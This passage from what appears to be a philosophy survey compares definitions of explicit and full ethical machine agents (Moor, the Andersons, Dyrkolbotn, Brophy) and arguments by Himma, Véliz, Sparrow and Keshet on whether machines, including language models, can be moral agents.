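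The formal definition has a gap. If nobody can find any ethical sorting of options in a machine, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues treat *R* as empty and assume that the machine groups options as people do. The first condition for an explicit agent then holds because an empty *R* cannot violate it, and the second holds because people never group acceptable options with unacceptable ones. A floor cleaner that moves at random would therefore be an explicit ethical agent, as long as its maker had never promised that it would not push anyone. This contradicts their informal account. They could exclude the random cleaner by requiring *R* to contain at least one option.

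The definition's emphasis on what people can guarantee is harder to fix. Suppose engineers prove that a care robot will always leave a patient alone after a fully autonomous refusal. By this definition, the robot stops being an explicit ethical agent in such cases once they finish the proof, although nothing about the robot has changed. Moor asked why ethical robots could not be "more like angels than us", since designers need not give them human temptations. He could count a robot that weighed everything relevant and never failed as a perfect explicit agent, but Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would count it as an implicit one if its makers could guarantee its behaviour.

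Their definition makes more sense for the law. A toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned, and the ordinary rules on defective products apply. But a driverless car may have to break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident, and nobody can list in advance every situation where it should. The maker can promise only that the car will take certain things into account. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think courts would then need something closer to the standard of due care they apply to people.

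*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) proposes that European regulators keep Moor's four kinds of agent but also rate each system's complexity, autonomy and predictability. Czyszczoń regards most current AI systems as implicit agents because their moral behaviour consists of hard-coded safety constraints. That description fits many safety devices, but not a language model whose developers trained it on written principles.

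### Behaving well and reasoning about ethics

In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) point out that Moor's scheme uses "ethical" in two senses. An implicit ethical agent is ethical because it behaves as ethics requires, so its opposite would be something like a cash machine designed to steal customers' bank details. An explicit ethical agent is ethical because it reasons about ethics, so its opposite is an amoral machine, such as a car that has seat belts but does no reasoning about safety. They propose calling machines that are ethical in the first sense "ethically aligned" and describing those that are ethical in the second as having a capacity for ethical reasoning.

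A machine can behave ethically without reasoning about ethics, and the reverse is also possible. The aggressive version of Vanderelst and Winfield's robot evaluated what would be good for the human in order to prevent it. It behaved much less ethically than a cash machine does, but it came much closer to reasoning about ethics. It is therefore misleading to rank Moor's kinds of agent by how well they behave.

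Cave and colleagues also ask how much ethical reasoning a machine does. They imagine one that watches patients through a camera, estimates their blood sugar from the video, and offers insulin when the level reaches a fixed threshold. The machine solves a difficult factual problem when it estimates blood sugar, but only a trivial ethical problem when it applies the threshold. They contrast this machine with the Andersons' health-care robot, which has to learn when protecting a patient's health should override her autonomy. Cave and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty relative to the information and resources the machine has.

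This helps to explain why the cash machine seems so different from MedEthEx, but it also implies that MedEthEx did nearly all its ethical reasoning while learning its rule. Applying the learned rule to the next patient is about as trivial as applying the insulin threshold. A hospital that installed only the finished rule would get the same advice from a machine that hardly reasoned about ethics at all. This difference matters to ethicists, who might discover something from the learning, but not to people who mainly want good advice.

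### Ten criteria for language models

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that the older criteria for artificial moral agents suit machines with readable rules and are of little use for language models. Nobody can find the reason for a verdict among a model's billions of parameters. He proposes ten criteria that people can apply mainly to what a model does:

- **Moral concordance:** its answers stay within the range of defensible human judgements.
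- **Context sensitivity:** it responds to the details that matter in a situation.
- **Normative integrity:** it keeps to a defined set of values and resists the biases in its training data.
- **Metaethical awareness:** it acknowledges reasonable disagreement and the limits of what it knows.
- **Systemic resilience:** it continues to behave well when people attack it or conditions are difficult.
- **Trustworthiness:** its record on the other criteria gives people good reason to rely on it.
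- **Corrigibility:** people can correct or retrain it.
- **Partial transparency:** it gives useful though incomplete insight into its decisions.
- **Functional autonomy:** it can do morally important work without constant supervision.
- **Moral imagination:** it finds sound responses to new dilemmas and can criticise accepted norms.

Brophy assumes that language models are not moral agents and asks whether they are fit to do morally important work, such as driving a public bus. He accepts comparing them to an actor who plays a virtuous person, provided that the actor reliably does what such a person would do. A model that met all ten criteria would still not satisfy Moor's 2006 definition unless it represented ethics explicitly. It would probably satisfy the 2007 definition, because it would act as if it had principles in many different situations.

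Some of the criteria conflict, such as moral imagination and moral concordance. Brophy discusses a model trained on texts from the American South before the Civil War, which might condemn Huckleberry Finn for helping Jim escape. He wants a model with enough moral imagination to approve of Huck's choice, but most of the people who wrote those texts would have called that approval a failure of moral concordance. Brophy can reply that concordance only requires a defensible answer, but then someone has to decide which answers are defensible, and the model's agreement with the people around it will not settle that. He also acknowledges that there are no good ways yet to measure the ten criteria.

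His account of transparency shows how much the definitions differ. He would accept what he calls "sound confabulation", an explanation that does not describe what produced the answer but still justifies it well. The Andersons would not, because they want the machine to cite a principle it is actually following. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think the reasons a machine gives are no guide at all, because different theories can recommend the same action, so the machine could cite a theory that played no part in its choice.

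That objection applies to a machine that produces its explanations separately from its choices, but not to the Andersons' GenEth, which cites the condition that determined its choice. The older program, MedEthEx, learned its rule from cases, although Brophy describes it as an example of hard-coded rules. A machine can therefore learn from examples and still give accurate reasons, at least in a very small field.

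### Six conditions and four machines

These definitions contain six conditions between them:

1. **Representation:** something in the machine stands for ethical considerations.
2. **Own evaluation:** the machine assesses its options by those considerations, instead of having its designers rule out the bad ones beforehand.
3. **Conflicts:** it can resolve conflicts between considerations.
4. **New cases:** it can deal with situations that nobody specified individually.
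5. **Justification:** it can give the consideration that determined its choice.
6. **Effect on action:** its evaluation controls what it does.

| Condition | Cash machine | MedEthEx | Winfield's rescue robot | Language model trained on written principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | No | Three duties | Physical danger only | Probably, but hard to locate |
| Own evaluation | No | Yes, once a person has described the patient | Yes | Yes |
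| Conflicts | No | Yes | Only by a fixed priority | Yes, but inconsistently |
| New cases | No | 14 kinds of patient | New positions in the arena | A very wide range |
| Justification | No | Yes | No | Persuasive, but may leave out causes |
| Effect on action | No | No, it only advises | Yes | Unreliable |

The cash machine meets none of the conditions. Its checks control whether it pays out, but they concern balances and limits, and only its designers thought about why those matter. The other three machines meet some of the conditions fully and others partly or not at all. MedEthEx can justify a choice but cannot carry it out, whereas the rescue robot acts on its choices without being able to justify them.

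All the definitions exclude the cash machine. They give different results for the other three:

| Definition | MedEthEx | Winfield's rescue robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moor in 2006 | Explicit, except that it does not act | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Moor in 2007 | Explicit | Doubtful | Probably explicit |
| The Andersons | Explicit | Not explicit | Doubtful |
| Dyrkolbotn and colleagues | Implicit | Unclear | Probably explicit |
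| Cave and colleagues | Reasons about ethics, but mainly while learning | Hardly reasons about ethics | Reasons about ethics |

The widest disagreement is between the Andersons and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues. The Andersons regard MedEthEx as explicit because a rule that anyone can read determines its every answer. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues consider the program implicit because that same rule lets people predict exactly what it will recommend. A language model roughly meets their two conditions for being explicit, because it is harder to predict and its written principles give at least some idea of how it will behave. But nobody has shown that those principles predict its behaviour better than any other theory would.

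Accounts also differ on whether the Andersons' program Jeremy is an explicit ethical agent. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates Moor's explicit agents with a machine that uses formal methods to estimate utility, which describes Jeremy well. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues classify a machine that only calculates the best outcome from a table of numbers as implicit, but they would count a person who tried to apply utilitarianism as an explicit utilitarian even if she always got the sums wrong. The comparison is fair in one way, since Jeremy does not understand why pleasure matters. But then the missing feature is understanding, and making Jeremy less predictable would not provide it.

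The rescue robot is hard to classify on Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' account because it resembles two of their examples. It follows fixed code, like their car that always avoids people, which they say does no ethical reasoning. But nobody could guarantee what the robot would do when two people were in danger, so it could fail. Their proof shows that a machine cannot be both implicit and explicit, but a machine may be neither.

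Moor seems right that the difference can be a matter of degree, and a buyer would learn more from the six conditions than from the label. The two most important conditions are that the machine evaluates its options and that this evaluation affects what it does. Without the first, the machine is only as ethical as the limits its designers built in, and without the second, it is at best an adviser. Justification is valuable mainly as evidence that the machine meets these two conditions. Unpredictability should not be a condition, because then every improvement in our understanding of a machine would count against its being an explicit ethical agent.

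### Too cheap or too demanding

Müller doubts that machine ethics has a consistent subject because he sees a dilemma in how to define it. A weak definition may count a machine as having an ethics even if it cannot reflect or even act, though most people would not normally say that such a machine has one. A strong definition requires something closer to a real moral agent, and at present there may be no such machines. The rescue robot and MedEthEx illustrate the problem with weak definitions rather well, since the robot does not reflect and MedEthEx does not act.

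Müller supports the first half with a comparison in an essay for AI4Europe (2021). Suppose a driverless car follows the rule "if *H* = 1 and *M* = 0, set *B* = 1". The rule looks purely mechanical, but it starts to sound like an obligation once someone explains that *H* stands for a human on the road, *M* for movement and *B* for the brakes. A toaster follows the same rule, with *H* for a pressed button, *M* for overheating and *B* for the heating coils, yet nobody thinks it has a duty to avoid burning the toast. He concludes that people read obligations into machines that have none.

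The comparison shows that a label is not enough to make a number represent something. If someone renamed MedEthEx's three duties "heat", "moisture" and "time", the program would run as before. Its numbers stand for duties only because people connect them with patients when they answer its questions. The rescue robot's danger scores more plausibly represent something, because the tracking system and the simulator connect them with where people are.

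Moor did not answer Müller in the work discussed here, but he would probably say that many machines could fall between a toaster and a person. A toaster applies one rule in one kind of situation, while an explicit agent must handle various situations and find a reasonable resolution when considerations conflict. Moor also thought that robots could be competent in some situations and not in others, so he would not expect a definition to include either everything or nothing.

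The best evidence for this answer is the Andersons and Berenz's eldercare robot, which acts on a learned principle and can cite it. Within its small field, the robot meets all six conditions to some extent, so Moor's category has at least one member.

However, the robot still meets little more than the weakest standard for an explicit ethical agent. People chose the cases it learned from, and the published method gives it no way to question its own principle. Guarini thought that a moral agent must be able to do this, and Müller's mention of reflection suggests that he would agree. A language model can criticise a principle when asked, but its criticism may not affect what it does the next day. If reflection has to change later conduct, Müller may be right that no current machine qualifies.

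Müller would give up the idea of ethics for machines and speak only of good machines, in the sense that a good knife does its job well. The obligations would belong to the machines' makers. This is attractive because it keeps responsibility with people, but the makers of a care robot would still have to choose between giving it fixed limits and having it weigh a patient's refusal against the harm she risks. They would therefore still face the question of what separates implicit from explicit ethical machines, now as a question about design.

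### Explicit and full ethical agents

If Müller worries that explicit agents may be too much like toasters, Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, has the opposite worry. He thinks that they may become indistinguishable from full ethical agents, at the cost of what we used to mean by morality. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers who want a moral machine have to treat morality as a procedure that it can carry out.
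2. Kantian and utilitarian procedures are hard to implement, partly because a machine has to work out which of countless facts are relevant.
3. Designers therefore turn to mixed systems and to learned virtues, and judge the results by the machine's behaviour.
4. If good behaviour is enough, conscience and other features of a person's inner life are one way to be moral but not a requirement.
5. Nothing important then separates an explicit agent from a full one.

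Beavers calls the result ethical nihilism because it leaves out the inner sanctions, such as a guilty conscience, on which traditional ethics relies. Being responsible for a harm would mean only having caused it. He sees a precedent in the word "thinking", starting with Turing's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

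Moor would probably answer that a full ethical agent must also be conscious and have free will, so better performance alone cannot turn an explicit agent into a full one. A chess program does not become conscious by winning, and a machine that judged every patient as well as the best nurse need not be conscious either. The two kinds of agent would still differ even if nobody could tell them apart by their decisions.

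This answer is correct by Moor's definitions, but the difference has become harder to see since he wrote. In 2007, the wide range of people's moral judgements also helped to distinguish them from any machine Moor expected in the near future, but language models now give such judgements on almost any subject. The distinction therefore depends mainly on features that are hard to observe, and Beavers expects people to stop caring about the distinction when that is the case.

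Brophy judges language models by their behaviour, as Beavers feared, but still denies that they are moral agents and thinks the blame for their mistakes probably lies with designers, companies and regulators. Someone can accept that behaviour is the right test for using a machine without accepting that behaviour is all there is to morality. Beavers has a stronger case against people who define morality itself as a decision procedure, because that definition leaves them no other way to describe a full ethical agent.

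### Whether lesser agents are agents

Moor assumes in his scheme that a machine can be a lesser kind of ethical agent. In 2006 he rejected two arguments open to those who see a bright line between full ethical agents and everything else. One is that only full ethical agents are ethical agents at all, and the other is that no machine could ever become a full one.

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, thinks Moor was wrong about the first argument. He holds that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents. They may model moral behaviour, and people may use them in ways that matter morally, but neither makes a machine an agent. Wandmacher agrees with Moor that the second argument fails, so there could be moral machines, but they would have to be full moral agents. If this is right, Moor's advice to aim for explicit agents and leave full ones for later was a mistake, because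 there is no lesser kind of ethical agent to aim for.

Moor would probably reply that he needs only the computer scientists' modest sense of "agent", together with Dennett's intentional stance. He might also return to the chess program, which lacks consciousness but really does play chess. It would be strange to insist that it only models playing.

The chess example helps less than it first appears to, because a good move is good regardless of who makes it or why, whereas many people think an action's moral worth depends on the reason behind it. Moor invited this objection by saying that explicit agents act from ethics. Even Kant's self-interested shopkeeper acts for a reason of his own. If a machine is an agent only because it is useful to describe it as one, it is hard to see how it could act from ethics in anything like Kant's sense.

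Moor could give up that claim without losing much. Cave and colleagues avoid the word "agent" because of disputes like this, and speak of machines with a capacity for ethical reasoning. They use "reasoning" to mean only processing information to solve a problem. Wandmacher could accept that such machines exist while denying that they are agents. A hospital would still have the same practical reasons to find out whether a robot can weigh a patient's refusal or merely has built-in limits.

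## Whether a machine can be a moral agent at all

Moor set full ethical agency aside as too ambitious for the time being. Many philosophers think machines will never have it. They argue that machines lack feelings, reasons of their own, lives in which a decision could matter to them, or the ability to commit themselves to anything. If sound, some of these arguments would show only that nobody should blame a machine, while others would show that no machine makes moral decisions. One also casts doubt on whether ethicists can improve practice by building such machines.

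### Doing right and being responsible

The Andersons reply to objections of this kind by distinguishing between doing the morally correct thing, which includes justifying it with an acceptable principle, and being morally responsible for it. They agree that responsibility requires intentionality and some kind of free will, and that it would be hard to show that a machine has either. But they think a machine needs neither to do the right thing and explain why it is right. Suppose a care robot stops asking the religious man to take his antibiotic, and cites the rule that carers should accept fully autonomous refusals. On the Andersons' view, the robot has acted correctly and justified its action, even if only the people who built and used it could be to blame for a mistake.

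Moor reaches a similar position by comparing ethics with chess. A chess program is not conscious, but it receives the information it needs and processes it well enough to make reasonable moves. Nobody would say that its lack of free will prevents it from playing at championship level. Moor suspects that free will seems necessary for ethics only because people have temptations to overcome, which a robot need not have. If a robot did harm, he would hold it causally responsible and repair it.

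Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, object that chess and ethics have different kinds of goals. Winning is external to the player and concerns only chess, so a bad person can be an excellent player. In their Aristotelian virtue ethics, the goal is to be good, which involves the whole person and every part of life. They add that a machine can choose only the means to a goal that people have given it.

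This is a good reason not to call a competent machine virtuous. It is a weaker objection to the Andersons, because people can judge a visiting nurse's decision about one patient without knowing how she treats her family. A hospital could judge a robot's decision about a refusal in the same way.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that machines can be moral agents without having minds, a view they called "mind-less morality". On their account, an agent must be able to respond to its surroundings (interactivity), change its state without outside prompting (autonomy) and adapt its behaviour (adaptability). They consider such an agent morally accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, but morally responsible only if it also has the right intentional states.

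In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) replies that nobody can identify a moral agent without also regarding it as open to praise and blame. A guard dog that learns to bite visitors supports her point. The dog responds, acts unprompted and adapts, and its owner should stop it, but few people would call it a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders's accountability, much like Moor's causal responsibility, helps identify which machine caused an accident, but it does not supply what critics say machines lack.

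### Consciousness and feeling

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from the idea that moral agents are accountable for what they do, in the sense that involves praise and blame:

1. Only a being that can choose its acts freely and knows right from wrong is accountable for them.
2. Both of these capacities presuppose consciousness.
3. Praise and punishment also make sense only for a being that can feel something like pride or shame.
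4. So a machine without consciousness is not a moral agent.

Himma counts a choice as free only if the agent directly causes its behaviour. Someone who lashes out because a drug has made them uncontrollably angry has not chosen to do so. Knowing right from wrong involves having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases.

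None of these abilities obviously requires consciousness, and language models now show at least the outward signs of most of them when someone describes a case clearly. The argument therefore depends heavily on the point about pride and shame. That point is a strong reason not to punish a machine, but a being might know that an action is wrong even if punishing it would make no sense.

Véliz explains more fully why feeling might matter. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and apologise for its mistakes without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform, and that neither can be moral agents:

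1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons.
2. A fact can be a moral reason for someone only if she cares about it.
3. A being that cannot feel pleasure or pain cannot care about anything.
4. There is no good evidence that algorithms can feel.
5. So there is no good reason to regard algorithms as moral agents.

Véliz says that if a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the strain on that person's arms is part of an instruction for the robot rather than a reason. Similarly, if a zombie steps on someone's foot and stops when she says it hurts, it is unclear whether her pain was its reason for stopping. Psychopaths can be very intelligent and can report what others consider wrong, but they feel no guilt or sympathy, and Véliz agrees with philosophers who deny that they are full moral agents.

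The Andersons accept that people need empathy to act morally, but they think someone might train a machine to take suffering into account without giving it emotions. They add that emotions often prevent people from doing the right thing. Their view gets some support from people born with a rare inability to feel physical pain, who can still learn that stepping on someone's foot hurts that person and move away for that reason. Véliz can reply that these people know other kinds of suffering, and she does not require anyone to have felt every kind of pain. Still, the example suggests that people can act on reasons they know only indirectly.

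*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) challenges the requirement more directly. Semler imagines a robot that has every sophisticated capacity except consciousness, and asks whether it would lack anything a moral agent needs. To be a moral agent, the robot would have to be able to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. By "consciousness", Semler means the felt quality of experience, not the availability of information for reasoning, which a moral agent obviously needs.

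Acting in the relevant sense requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and Semler argues that none of these has to feel like anything. Someone can believe, without any accompanying experience, that Switzerland is a country, and bring her passport because of that belief. A teacher can want a marker for writing on the board without feeling any longing for it.

These examples are limited because they come from the lives of conscious people. Perhaps an unfelt belief counts as a belief only because its owner could bring it to mind. Semler also mentions companies, which some philosophers regard as moral agents although they have no experiences of their own. But Semler acknowledges that companies have conscious members, so there is no uncontroversial example of moral agency without any consciousness. Still, the leading theories define belief by what it represents or by its connections with behaviour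 and other mental states, so critics who require consciousness have to explain what those theories leave out.

A functionalist about morality would say that anything that behaves like a moral agent in every respect is one. In response, Véliz doubts that machines will ever behave that well, because they follow proxies for moral reasons. For example, a robot programmed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. She also fears that designers and owners will escape blame if people call machines moral agents.

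The vaccination example is less convincing now than it was in 2021. A language model can recognise, without a special exception, that an injection can make a child cry and still be good for her. Models make other mistakes, but researchers can measure how often. Véliz's fear about blame is reasonable and a good reason to keep designers legally responsible, but the bad effects of calling something an agent do not show that it isn't one.

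If Himma's argument is sound, a machine without consciousness cannot be a full ethical agent. Moor would accept this, because he included consciousness in his definition. Véliz goes further and holds that explicit and full ethical agents are the same category, since nothing without feeling could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. If "adequately" refers to behaviour, language models already provide some evidence against her. If it means responding because one cares, she may be right, but then she requires more than most definitions of explicit agents do. Neither argument affects the claim that building ethical machines links theory and practice, because the gap that a machine exposes in Ross's theory exists whether or not the machine can feel.

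### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wrote about weapons that would choose and attack targets without human control. According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they thought existing objections to such weapons were too contingent, because the objections concerned shortcomings that might not last. They looked for objections that better technology would not remove.

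One of their objections is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules that a machine could follow. The other would apply even to a machine that always made the right choice:

1. When lives are at stake, whoever makes the decision ought to act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent has to take something as a reason, for instance by believing that it counts in favour of the action.
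3. Machines do not have attitudes of this kind.
4. So there is something wrong with letting a machine decide whom to kill, even if it chooses exactly as a good soldier would.

Purves and colleagues compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who fights well and obeys the rules but is unmoved by moral considerations. People would be uneasy about sending him to war, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting many soldiers like him. People would also object to a soldier who shoots only legitimate targets but does so out of racial hatred.

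Neither soldier is quite like a machine. The racist acts for a bad reason, whereas the machine, on Purves and colleagues' account, acts for no reason. Some of the unease about the sociopath probably comes from what he might do when nobody is watching, and a machine should not cause that unease if engineers could guarantee its behaviour.

The argument also has a strange consequence, which Purves and colleagues accept. A landmine that could distinguish soldiers from civilians would be choosing whom to kill without having the right reasons, so the objection would apply to it but not to an ordinary mine, which kills whoever steps on it. They reply that sparing civilians could outweigh the objection. They do not call for an absolute ban on autonomous weapons, because the objection could likewise be outweighed if such weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

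Reasons matter in hospitals too. Suppose one nurse leaves the religious man alone because she respects his decision, and another does so because her shift is about to end. Both treat him the same way, but he could fairly resent the second nurse if he learned her reason. If a machine cannot respect him, he loses something when it replaces the first nurse, though probably less than patients lose when a tired nurse wrongly pressures them.

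A functionalist could argue that machines can have reasons. On this view, a machine treats a patient's long-standing beliefs as a reason if information about them reliably leads it to accept his refusal in suitable cases. Purves and colleagues would answer that this describes a cause of the machine's behaviour but does not show that the machine takes anything to be a reason. More tests of the machine would not settle this disagreement, since both sides could accept the same facts about its behaviour.

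If their argument about reasons is sound, it rules out both full agency and Moor's stronger claim that explicit agents act *from* ethics. A machine could still represent duties, weigh them and act on the result, and theorists could still learn from it.

Their other objection is more serious for theorists, because if no rules can capture moral judgement, making a theory more exact will not make it correct. Moor replies that even if ethics has no algorithm, people somehow make good ethical decisions, and a robot might use a similar procedure. Language models may be an example, since nobody wrote out rules for most of their moral judgements. But this reply does more to defend the possibility of ethical machines than to help theorists, who cannot improve a theory with a procedure that nobody can state.

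### Whose decision it is

Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that ethics is personal in a way that science is not. He imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another decade in worse health. Otherwise, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher, but he has often put his own family first. Adam loves him and does not know what to do. He consults an app that can very accurately reproduce the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows its suggestion, and sleeps well that night.

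Sparrow expects readers to find Adam's behaviour foolish and shallow. They would not think this of someone who used an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage, or who followed a good mechanic's advice about a noisy engine. From this contrast he develops an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. A moral decision belongs to the person who faces it, and she remains responsible for it whatever advice she takes.
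2. The weight that moral advice deserves depends partly on the life and character of the person who gives it.
3. A decision could belong to a machine only if it made sense to suppose that the machine might feel remorse.
4. Machines lack the lives, faces and bodies that allow people to tell real remorse from a pretence, or wisdom from foolishness.
5. So machines cannot make ethical decisions, and their moral advice has no authority.

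Sparrow does not think morality is a matter of opinion, because Adam would have no dilemma if every answer were equally good. Sparrow also thinks people are often right to ask for advice. A friend who once faced the same decision about her own father might help Adam see what is at stake, partly because of what she has been through. Sparrow remarks that the same words can be profound when a morally admirable person says them and banal when they are printed on a tea towel.

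The Andersons could use their distinction here. Adam is responsible for his decision, and perhaps at fault for thinking so little about it, but the app may still have given the right answer. If another son agonised for a week and made the same choice, the outcome for Zack and the three patients would be the same. Sparrow would reject this separation, because he follows Gaita in holding that shallow thinking is itself a way of being wrong, not merely a cause of wrong answers. This is a plausible criticism of Adam, but a less plausible account of whether the doctors should continue treatment, which is what Adam asked the app.

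The story is also about a son and his father, whereas much of applied ethics concerns strangers. Patients are entitled to similar treatment whichever nurse is on duty, so hospitals have good reason to write policies that make decisions about refusals depend less on who makes them. Sparrow himself denies that two people in Adam's position could decide differently and be equally right. So there is a right answer for a machine to give, even if the decision is not its own.

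His argument about faces and bodies is harder to assess. Some people are born with facial paralysis, and nobody should conclude that they cannot feel remorse. Sparrow could reply that others recognise their remorse in different ways, because they share a human life. He allows that people might be justified in attributing remorse to a machine if it had an expressive body and lived alongside them. But he suspects it would then be unclear whether it was a machine at all. His view allows for a very humanlike artificial being, but it excludes today's care robots and chatbots.

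If Sparrow's objection is sound, it is more damaging than the others. Machines could be neither full nor explicit ethical agents, because none of their decisions would be ethical decisions. The Andersons' use of experts would also be hard to defend, because Sparrow denies that there is any ethical expertise, or any collection of ethical truths that a machine could learn from. MedEthEx's rule would then summarise what some ethicists said, and a nurse would have little reason to follow it.

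However, the same criticism would apply to a bioethicist who derived the rule by hand and published it in a textbook. Sparrow seems willing to accept this, since he calls the gap between theoretical skill and wisdom "the skeleton in the closet" of academic applied ethics. His objection is therefore mainly to guiding practice by collecting verdicts and generalising from them, whether a person or a machine does it. He leaves a modest role for theory, since explaining a concept such as expected utility can help someone think about a decision. The value of this help does not depend on who gives it, so a machine could provide it as well as a book can.

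### Sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues specifically about language models and related systems:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard actions as one's own.
3. An agent with these features has the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
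4. Language models have neither feature.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

A thought has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the person who has it. Someone who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" knows what her thought is about, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer because they learn statistical relations between words without grasping what the words mean.

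He also denies that models choose what they write. At each step, a model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score *z*. A formula converts these scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / the sum of e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over every token *j*

The system then usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities. *T* is the "temperature", a number that a developer or user sets, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose that a model is advising on a patient's refusal and has to pick one of two tokens, one for "accept" and one for "try again". With invented probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, other settings would give these results:

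| Setting | Accept | Try again |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the most probable token | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Temperature 2 | 60% | 40% |

Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice. Rolling dice to make decisions would not give a nurse free will. But a language model can run without the draw, by always picking the most probable token, and Keshet still would not call it an agent. The important question is whether anything like judgement produces the probabilities, and we cannot learn this from how the system picks a token.

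Keshet's reasons for thinking that nothing does so come largely from how models learn. Developers train them to predict text, a goal that does not include meaning or truth. But a system can acquire abilities that are not part of its training goal. Evolution favoured human brains that helped people survive and reproduce, and those brains came to understand mathematics. Keshet also says that models do not use sampling during training. That is true of the first stage, but in later stages developers commonly have a model sample whole responses and reward the better ones.

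Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, so they would accept that a machine with the right organisation could have beliefs. Keshet answers that producing the same outputs as a person does not make a machine's states meaningful to it. This objection works against someone who looks only at outputs. But most functionalists also care about how internal states affect one another, so they would want to know more about what happens inside a model before taking either side.

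Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier events determined it, usually provided that it came from a process that responds to reasons. Keshet says his account is compatible with this view but language models do not meet its conditions, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. Yet a process could be statistical and still respond to reasons. Models often respond to morally relevant facts, such as whether a patient understands her illness. However, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models also respond too much to how someone tells the story. A compatibilist might conclude that they respond to reasons imperfectly.

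Keshet has a stronger case about commitment. A model may say that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. His claim that it cannot reconcile the two is too strong, since current models can discuss such a conflict when someone points it out. But a model may retain nothing from the first conversation that would make it notice the conflict. Even perfect consistency would not be enough for commitment. GenEth always follows its learned principle, but only because its code gives it no alternative. A person committed to a principle can break it and recognise that she has let herself down.

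If Keshet's argument is sound, language models cannot be full ethical agents and do not act from ethics in Moor's sense. They could still process ethical information, and Keshet accepts that people can judge their outputs by moral standards. The argument also does not affect the link between theory and practice, since ethicists can still assess a model's arguments on their merits.

### Testing a theory without being an agent

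To test a moral theory against cases, someone has to state it exactly, describe the cases, work out what the theory implies, and compare the results with considered judgements. People can supply the theory, the descriptions and the judgements, and a machine can do the rest. For example, a very short program could check three simple principles against the four patients from whom MedEthEx learned:

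| | Religious man | Patient who believes rumours | Man in denial about cancer | Depressed man with a facial growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicists' verdict | Accept | Accept | Try again | Try again |
| Accept every competent refusal | Accept | Accept | **Accept** | **Accept** |
| Try again unless the refusal is fully autonomous | Accept | **Try again** | Try again | Try again |
| Try again whenever refusing will cause harm | **Try again** | Accept | Try again | **Accept** |

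The bold entries conflict with the ethicists' verdicts. All three principles sound reasonable, but each fails on at least one patient. (The facial growth counts as a loss of benefit, not as harm, on the Andersons' scale.) The program can find these conflicts without having feelings, reasons, a life history or commitments.

The program does not show which side of a conflict is wrong. Someone who thinks doctors are too paternalistic might keep the first principle and decide that the ethicists misjudged the depressed man. A language model could suggest and argue for this view, but if Keshet is right, it could not adopt the view as its own, so ethicists would have to do that.

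Sparrow would question the test, because he doubts that the ethicists' verdicts have authority. But a machine can also check whether a theory contradicts itself, which doesn't require their verdicts. Suppose one hospital rule forbids carers to raise a treatment again after a patient refuses it, and another requires them always to correct a patient's false beliefs about it. A program could find that both rules apply to the woman who refuses dialysis, and that no carer can follow both. The hospital would then have to change one of them, regardless of anyone's view of moral authority.

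### A machine on an ethics committee

Practical ethics involves more than finding conflicts between principles and cases. Suppose a hospital ethics committee discusses the woman who refuses dialysis. Its members question the doctor, notice when a proposal sounds callous, and sometimes persuade one another. The patient's children may later ask one member why she supported the recommendation, and she can defend it, admit she was wrong, or apologise. If that member has spent years with dying patients, her colleagues may also have good reason to give her opinion extra weight.

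A machine could help in this discussion by recalling similar cases, pointing out inconsistencies and raising considerations the members had missed, and it might even persuade them. But if Himma and Sparrow are right, it could not be answerable to the children as a member is, because its apology would express no shame or remorse. Its advice would also not come from any experience of illness or loss.

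Behdadi and Munthe want philosophers to ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, instead of asking whether machines are really moral agents. Their question is useful for the committee, which might let a program comment on cases but not vote. Véliz finds their approach unsatisfying because, if a machine is not a moral agent, someone else has to take responsibility for what it does. The committee can meet her concern without first settling every question about consciousness, by naming a member who answers for any recommendation that relies on the program.

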